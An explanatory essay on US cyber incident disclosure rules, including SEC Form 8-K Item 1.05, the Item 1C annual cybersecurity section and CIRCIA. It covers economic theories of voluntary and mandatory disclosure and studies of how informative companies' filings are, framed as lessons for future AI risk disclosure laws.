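# What mandatory cyber disclosure rules teach about requiring companies to disclose AI risks

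## What the cyber disclosure rules require

Cyber disclosure rules are laws that require organisations to tell outsiders when someone has broken into their computer systems, or to describe how they guard against break-ins. The rules differ mainly in who receives the information. US state laws require organisations to notify the people whose data was stolen. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sets what companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors, requires them to include the information in public filings. Other laws require organisations to report to a government agency, which keeps the report confidential. Legislators have now also passed disclosure laws for artificial intelligence, for which the cyber rules are a precedent with several years of results.

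### Letters to the people affected

The oldest of these duties in the United States is breach notification. California passed the first state law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. The law requires a business to notify affected Californians without unreasonable delay when it learns that an intruder has probably obtained their unencrypted personal data, such as a name together with a Social Security number. All 50 states had such a law by the time the SEC (2023) adopted its own cyber rule.

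Federal rules add duties for particular industries. A hospital or health insurer must tell patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of their records. It must explain what types of information the intruder saw and how patients can protect themselves. If the breach involves more than 500 residents of one state, it must also notify prominent media there.

The duty to send these letters doesn't depend on whether the breach matters to the company's finances. A firm may have to write to a few hundred former customers about a theft too small for any shareholder to notice. But it usually doesn't have to send letters after an attack that shuts a factory for two weeks without affecting personal data, however much money it loses.

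### From guidance to a binding rule

The SEC approached cyber disclosure from the shareholder's perspective. In 2011 its staff issued guidance explaining that several general disclosure requirements could oblige a company to report cyber risks and incidents, even though no requirement mentioned cybersecurity by name. In 2018 the commissioners themselves issued fuller guidance that also covered the board's role in overseeing cyber risk and warned insiders against trading on news of a breach before it was public. Neither document set a deadline for reporting an incident.

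The SEC thought the results were patchy. It cited Audit Analytics data for 2021 showing that companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 days to disclose it, with a median disclosure time of 56 days. Its own search of 2022 filings found 35 reports of material cyber incidents among 71,505 filings on Form 8-K, the form companies use for news that cannot wait for the next quarterly report. The SEC conceded that the Audit Analytics data do not show when each company decided its breach was material, so they cannot be used to count how many disclosures were legally late. A count of filings also leaves out incidents that companies did not disclose, though the SEC did cite evidence of under-reporting.

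The SEC proposed binding rules in March 2022 and received more than 150 comment letters. The commissioners adopted a trimmed version by three votes to two on July 26, 2023, according to a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, argued that losing millions of files may matter to investors just as losing a factory in a fire may, in remarks reproduced by Cooley PubCo (2023). Many companies already disclosed cybersecurity information, but Gensler wanted disclosures that investors could compare.

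Most listed companies had to start reporting incidents on December 18, 2023, and smaller ones on June 15, 2024. Banking trade groups have asked the SEC to repeal this requirement.

### What "material" means

Companies have to report only material incidents. The definition of "material" comes from Supreme Court decisions on securities law and isn't specific to computers. A fact is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would care about it in deciding whether to invest. Courts also phrase the test as whether the fact would have significantly changed the "total mix" of public information.

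Some commenters wanted a firmer threshold, such as a fixed percentage of revenue. The SEC declined, reasoning that damage to a company's reputation or the theft of its designs can be serious without meeting a financial threshold. Companies must consider quantitative and qualitative factors together, and resolve doubts in favour of investors.

Suppose a listed company that runs dental clinics and takes in $800 million a year discovers that an intruder has copied the records of 200,000 patients. The clean-up will cost about $2 million, or 0.25% of revenue, and the clinics stay open. The breach would matter little to most investors, so the company could reasonably conclude that it is not material, though it would still have to notify the patients.

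Over the following days, its lawyers find that one insurer, which accounts for 30% of the company's revenue, has the right to cancel its contract after a breach like this one and is seriously considering doing so. The breach is now material, even though the intrusion and the clean-up bill have not changed, because nearly any shareholder would want to know that 30% of revenue is in danger. If the intruder had copied as many records from a hospital group with no such contract, that group might never have had to report anything to investors.

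### Item 1.05, step by step

A company must report a material cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of judging the incident to be material. People often misread the deadline as running from the day the company discovers the incident.

In the invented case, the company discovers the breach on Monday the 3rd and judges it material on Thursday the 13th. Its report is due on Wednesday the 19th, sixteen days after discovery. A second company with an identical breach on the same day, but which understood its contracts sooner, might have to file more than a week earlier. Both would have obeyed the rule, so the time between discovery and filing does not measure compliance.

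The rule requires a company to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", so that it can't put off the judgment indefinitely. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include a board committee postponing its meeting beyond the usual time and a company revising its internal procedures to add steps before anyone has to decide. A company also may not wait until it understands the whole incident. If it knows that intruders have reached its most important systems, it may already know enough to decide. The SEC originally proposed a stricter phrase, "as soon as reasonably practicable", but dropped it after companies complained that it would push them into deciding on too little information. The final wording leaves companies more room for judgment, and outsiders can rarely see how they use it.

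The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, along with its material impact on the company or the impact that is reasonably likely. The 2022 proposal would also have made companies state whether the attack was still going on, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether the company had fixed the problem. The SEC removed these requirements after commenters objected that such details would help the attackers or attract new ones. A company also need not give technical information about its systems or its planned response if that would hamper the response. A filing can therefore satisfy the rule and still omit most of what a security engineer would want to know.

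The rule's definitions cover systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a breach at a supplier counts. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting by renting all its computing. The definitions also treat a series of related intrusions as one incident, even if each would be trivial alone, so a company can't avoid reporting by assessing them separately.

Only the US Attorney General can authorise a delay on security grounds. A company may wait up to 30 days if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. The Attorney General can extend the delay by up to 30 more days and, in extraordinary circumstances, by a final period of up to 60 days for national security risks only. Any delay beyond that needs the SEC's agreement. A company cannot delay merely because it is still repairing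 its systems or because police are investigating, although any law enforcement agency may ask the Attorney General to authorise a delay.

Companies often will not know the full impact of an incident by the deadline. The first filing must then identify what is missing, and the company must file an amendment within four business days of determining or obtaining that information. This duty covers only the information that Item 1.05 originally required, so companies do not have to report every later development. A company may separately have to correct an earlier statement that turns out to have been untrue.

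### The voluntary report and the yearly account

Companies can also choose to report other events under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K. They use it for cyber incidents that they consider immaterial or have not yet assessed. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, encouraged them to do so and to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had judged material, so that investors could distinguish those incidents from the rest.

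Companies disclose the rest of the information once a year, in the annual report on Form 10-K. Item 1A of the report, "Risk Factors", lists what could harm the company and long predates the cyber rule. The 2023 rule added Item 1C, "Cybersecurity", for the disclosures required by the other half of the rule, known as Item 106. This requirement applies to financial years ending on or after December 15, 2023. A company must describe its processes, if any, for assessing and managing material cyber risks, and whether such risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. It must also explain how the board oversees cyber risks, which managers are responsible for them, and what expertise those managers have.

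The SEC cut back this part of its proposal too. It dropped a requirement to disclose whether any director had cyber expertise, and it declined to require numerical measures of risk or the results of outside audits. One commenter had predicted that a list of specific items would push companies towards boilerplate, generic text that could appear in almost any company's report. The SEC acknowledged this danger but expected that companies would have to describe their own circumstances in enough detail to limit it. Researchers have since been able to check that prediction.

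The telephone company AT&T used all these channels in 2024. Its annual report included the standing sections, 1A and 1C, and during the year it filed incident reports under both Item 8.01 and Item 1.05. The Item 1.05 report, dated July 12, concerned a theft of call logs that a hacker had claimed to have copied. The logs included records of the calls and texts of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers over about six months of 2022. AT&T learned of the hacker's claim on April 19, but the Justice Department approved delays in disclosure in May and June, so the public was not told for twelve weeks. AT&T wrote in the report that the theft had not had a material impact on its operations and that it did not expect one on its finances. Item 1.05 is reserved for material incidents, but an incident can be material for reasons other than money, so the filing was allowed. AT&T left investors to work out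 why this incident was material.

### Reports that stay confidential

A company can also report an attack to an authority that does not publish what it receives. Congress chose this approach for critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and power companies, in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Two major attacks, on the software supplier SolarWinds and on the Colonial Pipeline, had raised doubts about the government's reliance on voluntary reports, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) recounts.

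Under CIRCIA, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 72 hours start when the organisation reasonably believes the incident has happened, so it does not first have to judge whether the incident matters to shareholders. CISA may share the contents of reports with other federal agencies but may publish them only in anonymised form.

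More than four years after the law passed, the duty is still not in force. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending on November 10 and that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA in the meantime. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other reporting rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into that alignment (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, Federal News Network, 2026).

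Some companies argued that the SEC's public filings would defeat the purpose of CIRCIA's confidential ones. The SEC replied that the two serve different purposes, because CISA needs facts quickly so that it can respond and prepare, while investors need to know what an incident means for the company they own. This distinction seems right. A company can give CISA technical details that would be reckless to publish, and CISA can use them to warn other likely targets. But shareholders can't learn from these confidential reports whether a particular company has been attacked.

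### Three aims, and what success would look like

Disclosure rules can aim to inform investors, warn people at risk, or change what companies do. Evidence that a rule achieves one of these aims is only weak evidence that it achieves the others.

The SEC's stated purpose is to inform investors, and it wrote that it did not intend to influence whether or how companies manage cyber risk. The rules therefore succeed if people who read the filings can value a company more accurately than before. Share prices should respond when a filing contains real news, though a small price movement does not prove failure, because the incident may have been minor or investors may have already known about it. The yearly descriptions should help readers tell a well-defended company from a careless one. The SEC also hoped that, because companies must report every material incident, the absence of a report would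 suggest that there had been none. This works only if companies comply.

A warning works if people hear early enough, and in enough detail, to protect themselves. Someone whose Social Security number was stolen can freeze their credit file, and another company facing the same attackers can check its own systems. Useful measures of a warning are the time between theft and notice, the share of people who act on the notice, and the harm they avoid. Item 1.05 is poorly suited to warning people because the time limit for filing starts only once the company judges the incident material to shareholders, and few people whose data is stolen read SEC filings. The SEC expected some consumers and other companies to benefit, but as a side effect.

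Of the three, a change in conduct is the hardest to establish. The SEC listed among the rule's indirect effects that companies might spend more on security to have something respectable to describe. Success would mean fewer or less damaging breaches than without the rule, or at least a real change in spending, staffing or practice. Showing that requires a comparison, ideally with similar companies outside the rule, because attacks and defences also change from year to year for other reasons. A longer Item 1C would not be enough, since a company can lengthen its description without changing its defences.

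## What theory predicts when companies must disclose risks

A disclosure rule adds little if companies would reveal the same facts without it, and there is a well-known argument that they would. Grossman used the example of a seller of boxed apples to explain it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

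Suppose a seller offers boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may stay silent, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can reason that a seller with even three apples would have advertised "at least three", so the box must be empty. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best by printing the true number, even when it is low.

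Economists call this unravelling, and it works the same way with many companies. Suppose companies' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and at first only those worth more than 90 disclose. Investors price the silent companies at their average, which is 45. Any company worth between 45 and 90 then gains by disclosing. Once they do, the average of the silent companies falls to 22.5, which gives those worth between 22.5 and 45 a reason to disclose. The process stops only when investors value a silent company at zero.

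In the setting Grossman studied, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. But this holds only if disclosure is free and easy to check, and outsiders know that the company has the information. Cybersecurity fits these conditions badly, because the good news is usually that nothing has happened, which a company can't easily prove. Economists have shown that even when investors reason perfectly, some companies will stay silent if disclosure has a cost or if outsiders are unsure what they know.

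### When disclosure has a cost

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument in 1983. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general solution, which is simple to apply to companies worth between 0 and 100.

Suppose that disclosing costs a company 10. Somewhere there is a threshold value, t, at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If that company discloses, it is worth t − 10 after paying the cost. If it stays silent, investors know only that its value lies between 0 and t, so they price it at the midpoint, t/2. The two must be equal:

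t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

Companies worth more than 20 disclose. The rest stay silent, and investors price each of them at 10. A company worth 15 has no reason to disclose, because it would have only 5 left after paying the cost of 10. Investors are right about the silent companies on average, but they can't distinguish one worth 18 from one worth 2. In this example, the threshold for disclosing is always twice the cost. If disclosure costs 25, half of all companies stay silent, and if it costs 50, none disclose.

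Disclosure can cost a company much more than preparing the filing does. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a company's future cash flows. The usual example is a sales figure that attracts a competitor. A company that reports a break-in may lose customers or attract more attackers.

### When outsiders can't tell what a company knows

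Disclosure costs don't fully explain why managers withhold information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they also withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager may not have the information and can't prove that they lack it.

Suppose now that disclosure is free, but that a company knows its own value only with probability 0.5. Of 1,000 companies, 500 don't know their value, and these are worth 50 on average. Another 5t companies know that they are worth less than the threshold t and keep quiet. Their average value is t/2. Investors can't separate the two groups, so they price every silent company at the average of both. A company exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so that average must equal t:

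(500 × 50 + 5t × t/2) / (500 + 5t) = t, so t ≈ 41.

About 207 of the 1,000 companies are therefore hiding bad news. A company that knows it is worth 10 is still priced at about 41, because investors think it may be one of the 500 that know nothing.

If companies know their value with probability 0.9, only 100 of them are ignorant and the threshold falls to about 24. At 0.99 it falls to about 9. Companies can therefore withhold more bad news when investors think companies in general often fail to notice problems, and this is true even of companies that detect problems well. The slow detection times that the SEC cited suggest that such failures are common. An AI developer could stay silent in the same way if outsiders doubted that it could detect its own models' misbehaviour.

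Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model where investors can't tell whether they do. Both can apply to a single break-in. In the first weeks, outsiders can't know whether the company has noticed the break-in. Once ransomware has shut its warehouses, everyone knows the company is aware of the attack, and only the cost of giving details can explain its silence.

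In both models, companies volunteer only relatively good news, whereas real managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that such models can't account for how often managers forecast poor results. One likely reason is that the models' managers care only about today's share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue them for withholding bad news. The thresholds of 20 and 41 are therefore useful for seeing whether costs and ignorance make disclosure more or less likely, but much less useful for predicting how many companies will stay silent.

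### What a mandate changes and what it leaves alone

A well-enforced duty to disclose stops companies from hiding bad news they know about. In Dye's example, the 207 hiding companies would have to disclose. Only companies that don't know their value would then stay silent, so investors would price them at 50 instead of 41. The duty thus helps these companies, because investors no longer suspect them of hiding something.

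This also limits what investors can learn when a company reports no incident under the SEC's rule. Even if every company complied fully, the lack of a report would suggest only that the company knew of no material incident.

In the example with costs, a mandate forces the bottom fifth of companies to pay 10 each. Smith points out that disclosure doesn't change the average price of companies in this model, so for them the cost is a pure loss. The loss to society may be smaller, because when a competitor learns something useful from a filing, it gains part of what the disclosing company loses, and customers may benefit too. There is no such offsetting benefit if a criminal uses the information.

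A company that must disclose a risk can still choose how to describe it. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who must disclose news but chooses how informative the text is and whether it is simple or complex. Only sophisticated investors understand the complex version. Complexity may convey the news more precisely or keep some readers from understanding it, so a long, difficult filing could come from a candid company or an evasive one.

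The company also keeps some control over timing, because it decides when an incident is material. It has some control over the label too, because it could file everything under Item 1.05 out of caution. Gerding objected that such caution could "dilute the value" of Item 1.05 filings, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This is a pooling problem like the one in Dye's model. If companies report trivial incidents under the same heading as serious ones, investors have to price them all closer to the average.

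### The incentive not to look

A more serious gap is how hard companies look for problems, because a duty to disclose may make them look less. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that each sell a product that may harm buyers. Firms don't know at first how dangerous their products are, but they can pay to find out, at a cost that varies by firm.

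When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that investigates its risks can publish good results and withhold bad ones. If it doesn't investigate, it has nothing to publish, and buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result. Both facts make investigating more attractive. Under a mandate, the firm must publish bad results too, and buyers no longer take silence as a sign that it is hiding something. Firms therefore gain less from investigating, and fewer do it.

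The example of companies worth between 0 and 100 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of them can afford to investigate, so that the voluntary threshold is about 41. A company that investigates gets an average price of about 59, because it discloses any value above 41 and otherwise stays silent and is priced at 41. A company that doesn't investigate gets 41. If it cares only about its share price, it would pay up to about 17 to learn its own value. Under a mandate, it would pay nothing, because companies get 50 on average whether or not they investigate. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the value of investigating stays above zero under a mandate, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a more profitable price, but it is always lower than under voluntary disclosure.

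Polinsky and Shavell found that a disclosure mandate helps buyers make better decisions with whatever information firms have, but leads firms to gather less of it. They did not conclude that mandates are bad, because either effect can be larger and they found no simple condition for telling which will be. Whether their warning about firms gathering less information applies to cybersecurity depends on several assumptions.

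Most importantly, firms in the model can't use what they learn to make the product safer, because they choose their level of care before they investigate. But a company that finds an intruder in its network can remove the intruder, which may save it far more than the disclosure costs. This gives it a strong reason to keep looking, so the incentive problem is smaller for break-ins than for a product already on sale. Once the intruder is gone, the company gains less from paying investigators to establish exactly how many customer records were stolen, and might prefer not to know.

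The model also assumes that a firm learns nothing unless it pays to find out. But a company will learn of many cyber incidents however little it looks for them, because ransomware locks its files or, as happened to AT&T, a hacker boasts about the theft. The assumption fits much better when someone quietly copies data and leaves.

Another assumption is that the government doesn't control how much firms investigate. Polinsky and Shavell accept that requiring disclosure would clearly be right if the government could control this perfectly, but in practice its control is partial. Their example is US bicycle rules, which require manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long brake cables last. The SEC's rule controls investigation even less, since it sets no minimum for how closely companies must monitor their systems.

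The mandate in the model works because the state can at least sometimes find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this is realistic because the state can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Those powers help against a company that hid a report, but do little against one that never kept the logs that would have revealed a theft.

Buyers in the model are also good at interpreting a firm's silence. If they ignored it, firms would still investigate more under voluntary disclosure than under a mandate, because they could withhold bad results. But buyers would then pay too much for the riskiest products, which strengthens the case for a mandate.

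Finally, the result depends on who pays for the harm. If firms must compensate buyers for all harm, whether or not they were careless, buyers have no reason to care about the risk and the two disclosure regimes have the same effect. Firms still want to know the risk, because it determines what they will have to pay. If firms are liable only for carelessness, those that must disclose risks again have a reason not to investigate them, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing and its buyers bear the harm. Cyber incidents fall between these cases, because a company pays for its own shutdown but customers may bear some of the cost when thieves use their data. The incentive not to investigate should therefore be strongest for harm to outsiders, which warnings are meant to reduce.

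Buyers may also be able to protect themselves once they know of a risk, as people do when they freeze their credit files after a breach. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, this gives firms another reason to investigate and disclose risks, but firms would still hide sufficiently bad news if they could, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could still turn out better.

### Informative text or boilerplate

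Theory offers two rival predictions about the yearly account of cyber risk management in Item 1C. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) calls them the transparency channel and the compliance channel. Under the first, companies have to give investors credible new facts, which help them judge which companies could withstand an attack. Under the second, companies write standardised text that satisfies the lawyers but tells investors almost nothing new.

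Both views are consistent with long filings and near-perfect formal compliance, so observing these would not show which view is right. A better test is whether filings differ between companies in ways that track their actual security. If a company with weak defences and one with strong defences publish much the same paragraphs, that supports the compliance view, however detailed the paragraphs are.

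A careful company may have good reasons to write vague boilerplate. One is that attackers can read the filing. In most research on disclosure, the reader a company fears is a competitor. Haapamäki and Sihvonen argue that in cybersecurity the feared reader is an adversary who could exploit a description of the company's defences, and that vague text may therefore be a sign of sensible risk management rather than poor governance.

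This argument is persuasive for details that could plainly help an intruder, such as which software monitors a network or the fact that one division still lacks two-step logins. It doesn't justify vagueness about how often the board discusses security or what last year's incidents cost, because it is much harder to see how an intruder would benefit from that information.

When companies are vague for security reasons, there is also a side effect that resembles Dye's model. If some well-run companies say little to protect themselves, investors can't treat saying little as a bad sign. Badly run companies can then say little too, and investors will mistake some of them for prudent ones.

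The other reason is fear of lawsuits. If a company writes that it encrypts all customer data, and a thief then steals an unencrypted file, shareholders can quote the sentence in court. "We take measures designed to protect customer data" is much harder to prove false. Long, standardised wording may also protect a company. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite a 2021 study by Cazier and colleagues, which found that courts and regulators are less likely to judge such risk disclosures inadequate. The four industry experts whom Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed blamed generic Item 1C text on worries about litigation and on the sensitivity of some companies' data. Text analysis also links litigation risk with vaguer wording.

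But shareholders can also sue over what a company left out, which gives it a reason to report bad news promptly. A company that fears both kinds of suit might quickly report that an incident happened but describe it in the most general terms it can.

### How an annual report can matter without moving prices

The accounting scholars Frank Gigler and Thomas Hemmer showed in 1998 that a mandatory report can be valuable even if it contains no news by the time it appears, because it keeps companies honest in their earlier announcements. So if investors ignore the annual report, that might not be evidence for the compliance view.

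Suppose a company tells investors in May that a cyberattack will cost it about $5 million. Nobody outside the company can check this yet. But the company must publish audited accounts the following February, and if the attack actually cost $40 million, the accounts will probably show that the estimate was false. A manager who expects this has a reason to give an honest figure in May. Knowing this, investors believe the figure and the share price adjusts at once. When the accounts confirm the figure in February, the price barely moves. Without the accounts, investors would have had less reason to believe the announcement in May.

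In *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010), Ray Ball and two other accounting professors describe a version of this idea called the confirmation hypothesis. They stress that someone independent must verify the outcomes, because otherwise managers can exaggerate freely and investors have little reason to listen.

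Item 1C meets this condition poorly. It mostly describes processes and responsibilities, which don't show whether an earlier estimate was right, and auditors don't verify it as they verify the accounts. The most useful part is the statement on whether cyber risks have materially affected the company, which readers can compare with its incident reports. In the example, the audited accounts discipline the manager, and companies published such accounts long before the cyber rule.

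Haapamäki and Sihvonen offer Gigler and Hemmer's argument as one possible explanation for a weak market response to Item 1C, but accept that investors may find the text uninformative. A flat share price on the day the annual report is published fits both explanations. Incident reports offer a way to tell them apart. If Item 1C makes companies more truthful during the year, investors should trust incident reports more than they did before the rule, and share prices should respond more strongly to incidents of similar size.

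## What text analysis of annual reports found

Companies published the first Item 1C sections in early 2024, so researchers could start to check whether the text reflects companies' actual security. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of these sections by computer. They had matched 5,248 sections to financial databases, then excluded companies with missing data or very little revenue, and shells, funds and other special cases.

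### Length, bloat and specificity

Software can't directly measure whether a passage would help an investor, so Haapamäki and Sihvonen measured three things it can count, including length. The average section had 739 words, and half had between 516 and 925.

Another measure, "bloat", is meant to capture padding. It is the share of a section's length that disappears when a language model, GPT-4o mini, summarises it. The average was 0.59, so a section of average length would shrink to about 300 words.

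The measure of specificity was the number of names, dates, amounts, abbreviations and similar details that software recognised, divided by the number of words. The average was 0.05, or one detail in every 20 words.

Suppose a company writes: "We regularly test our incident response plan and use the results to strengthen our defences." This sentence has a specificity of zero, and almost any company could publish it. A more specific disclosure would be: "In March we tried to restore our billing system from backups after a simulated attack. It took nine days against a target of two, so we replaced the backup system and will repeat the test in October."

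Shareholders reading the new version learn roughly how long an attack might have stopped the company from billing customers, and they can look for the result of the second test next year. An attacker would learn little from it, because the company has already replaced the weak part. The new version has four details in 37 words, for a specificity of about 0.11.

But a company can score much higher without being informative. Take the sentence "Our CISO reports to the Audit Committee, the Risk Committee and the Technology Committee on our alignment with NIST CSF, ISO 27001 and SOC 2." A CISO is a chief information security officer, and the last three names are widely used security standards. The sentence has seven details in 25 words, a score of 0.28, yet the reader can't tell whether the company could survive an attack. Specificity counts the things a text names, whether or not they matter.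 This weakness is especially serious for Item 1C, because the rule requires companies to describe committees and job titles.

The bloat score may partly measure length. If a language model writes summaries of similar length for a 500-word section and a 900-word one, the longer section will look more bloated even if it has no more padding. Most of the company characteristics associated with longer sections were also associated with more bloat. Haapamäki and Sihvonen instead attribute this to companies adding both detail and filler when they put more work into the section. Either way, it is risky to be reassured by their comparison with management's discussion of financial results, which had an average bloat of 0.79 in an earlier study, because that part of the annual report is usually far longer.

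### New text about procedures

Most companies met the new requirement by adding text in Item 1C rather than moving their old cyber paragraphs there. The median company had 25 sentences about cybersecurity in its risk factors in 2023 and 26 in 2024, and it wrote another 29 in the new section.

To compare the subject matter, Haapamäki and Sihvonen trained a program to sort sentences into eight topics covered by the rule. They trained it on Item 1C sections whose sub-headings already identified the topic, then applied it to the risk factors.

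| Topic | Share of cyber sentences in risk factors, 2024 | Share in Item 1C, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Material risks | 76% | 13% |
| Processes for managing risk | 16% | 43% |
| Board oversight | 1% | 20% |
| Management's role | 1% | 13% |
| Oversight of suppliers | 5% | 5% |
| Other topics | 1% | 6% |

The risk factors mostly describe what could go wrong, while Item 1C mostly describes who is responsible and what procedures they follow. Before the rule, investors could find very little about responsibilities or procedures in the risk factors.

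Haapamäki and Sihvonen also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of proportions differ. It is calculated by multiplying each topic's share in one text by the logarithm of the ratio between its shares in the two texts, then adding up the results. Texts with the same topic shares score zero. The divergence was 0.01 between the risk factors of 2023 and 2024, and 5.92 between the risk factors and Item 1C of 2024.

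The larger figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast. It is the median for individual companies, and the formula gives enormous weight to a topic that is common in one text and almost absent from the other. Board oversight took up about 1% of the typical 26 sentences in the risk factors, so most companies probably had no sentence about it there. The formula gives a result between 1 and 2 when applied to the average shares in the table. That is still more than a hundred times the usual change from year to year, so the main finding holds.

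Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, classified by hand every cyber statement in the annual reports of 61 companies that had suffered ransomware attacks. For 2023, the median report had 24 such statements without Item 1C and 44 with it. The median number of statements about reducing risk rose from 1 to 19.

Companies may newly disclose things in their annual reports that they were already doing. The accounting firm EY found that the share of companies disclosing the use of an outside security adviser rose from 43% in 2023 to 87% in 2024. The increase is probably due to the rule, which now requires companies to say whether they use one, since it's unlikely that so many hired their first adviser in a single year.

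### Past attacks made no difference

A company's security is hard to observe from outside, so Haapamäki and Sihvonen used two rough indicators of security problems. About 16% of the companies had previously disclosed a cyberattack, and 6% had reported a material weakness in their IT controls. Neither indicator predicted the length, bloat or specificity of Item 1C. Companies that had disclosed an attack wrote sections about 1% longer than otherwise similar companies, with a margin of error from roughly 2% shorter to 5% longer.

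Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule set a minimum level of disclosure. When disclosure was voluntary, companies that had suffered a breach had a special reason to describe how they had responded. Now every company has to describe its processes, whether or not it has been breached.

This is plausible, and the result is less damning than it looks. A past attack is a poor guide to present security, since the victim may have rebuilt its defences. The scores also don't reflect what the details are about. Two companies that each wrote 700 words with 35 named details would score the same, even if one described a painful recovery and the other described its committees. But the result means that investors can't use length or specificity to spot companies with a troubled record.

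Company size mattered much more. Companies worth over $10 billion wrote about 900 words on average, and those worth under $10 million wrote about 500. Banks, other financial companies and utilities wrote more than most. Technology companies wrote about 11% more than similar companies in other industries, although they weren't more specific. Companies with a dedicated risk committee had longer and more specific sections, but that may be partly because they had one more committee to name.

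Companies also tended to write long or specific sections if the companies with the most similar businesses did. Haapamäki and Sihvonen interpret this as imitation. In the first year, however, many companies were drafting at the same time and had few examples to copy. Their sections may instead have been similar because they faced similar threats or hired the same law firms.

Companies with higher litigation risk wrote shorter and less specific cyber disclosures, which is consistent with the theory of cautious lawyers, but the effect was tiny. Haapamäki and Sihvonen measured litigation risk by the share of legal vocabulary in a company's previous annual report. A company one standard deviation above average on this measure wrote about 17 fewer words and included about one fewer named detail per thousand words. Its disclosure was also slightly less bloated, which is evidence against the idea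 that companies that fear lawsuits seek safety in long, standardised wording.

Together, the characteristics explained only 16% to 18% of the variation between companies. The rest could come from managers' preferences and drafting habits, or from unmeasured differences in security.

### When every company gives the same warning

*Public companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures* (Gao, Calderon and Tang, 2020) examined annual reports from 2007 to 2018, when companies disclosed cyber risks under general rules and SEC guidance. Over that period, more companies wrote about cyber risks, and they wrote at greater length, with a noticeable rise after the 2011 guidance. Large companies, companies in data-heavy industries and companies that had suffered breaches wrote the most.

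This growth meant that the mere presence of a cyber risk warning was no longer a useful signal to investors. In *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, Li, No and Wang (2018) found that before the guidance, companies that mentioned cyber risk were more likely to report an incident later. After the guidance, the link was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the guidance may have encouraged companies to disclose cyber risks regardless of how much risk they faced.

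By the time of the SEC's 2018 guidance, over 90% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, included a cyber warning, according to Audit Analytics' *Nearly 70% of affected public companies did not report cybersecurity breaches*. The presence of a warning could therefore, at best, distinguish those companies from the fewer than 10% without one.

In Li and colleagues' study, longer warnings still predicted future incidents. Companies in more danger may have more to write about. Length may also partly reflect candour, because the study could count only incidents that became public, and companies that write more openly about their risks may also report more of their breaches.

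Other researchers examined what the warnings say. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, compared the risk text of hacked companies with that of others, and used the comparison to give every listed company a risk score. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) divided each annual report into paragraphs, 638 on average, and compared them with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

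A company can raise its specificity score by listing its committees, but this works less well on methods that compare its report with the catalogue. However, those methods have trouble separating exposure from knowledge, because a company whose report closely matches the catalogue may be an attractive target or may just employ people who understand how attacks work.

### What ransomware victims wrote

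Adams and Moore avoided some of these problems by reading the statements themselves. They gathered 314 annual reports for 2018 to 2023 from 61 listed US companies that appeared in a university database of ransomware attacks from 2018 to 2021. They sorted 7,681 statements into possible future risks, measures to reduce risk, responses to an incident, and damage suffered. Two people independently sorted a trial sample of 595 statements, and their level of agreement was what researchers conventionally call substantial. Apart from the counts already given, the analysis leaves out Item 1C, so it mainly describes the older text.

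Only 18% of the companies had named ransomware as a risk before they were attacked, compared with 59% afterwards. Adams and Moore call this a blind spot, which seems a little harsh, because ransomware became much more common in those years and 94% of the companies had already warned that a cyberattack could disrupt their business. An investor who took that warning seriously would have expected disruption without knowing what would cause it.

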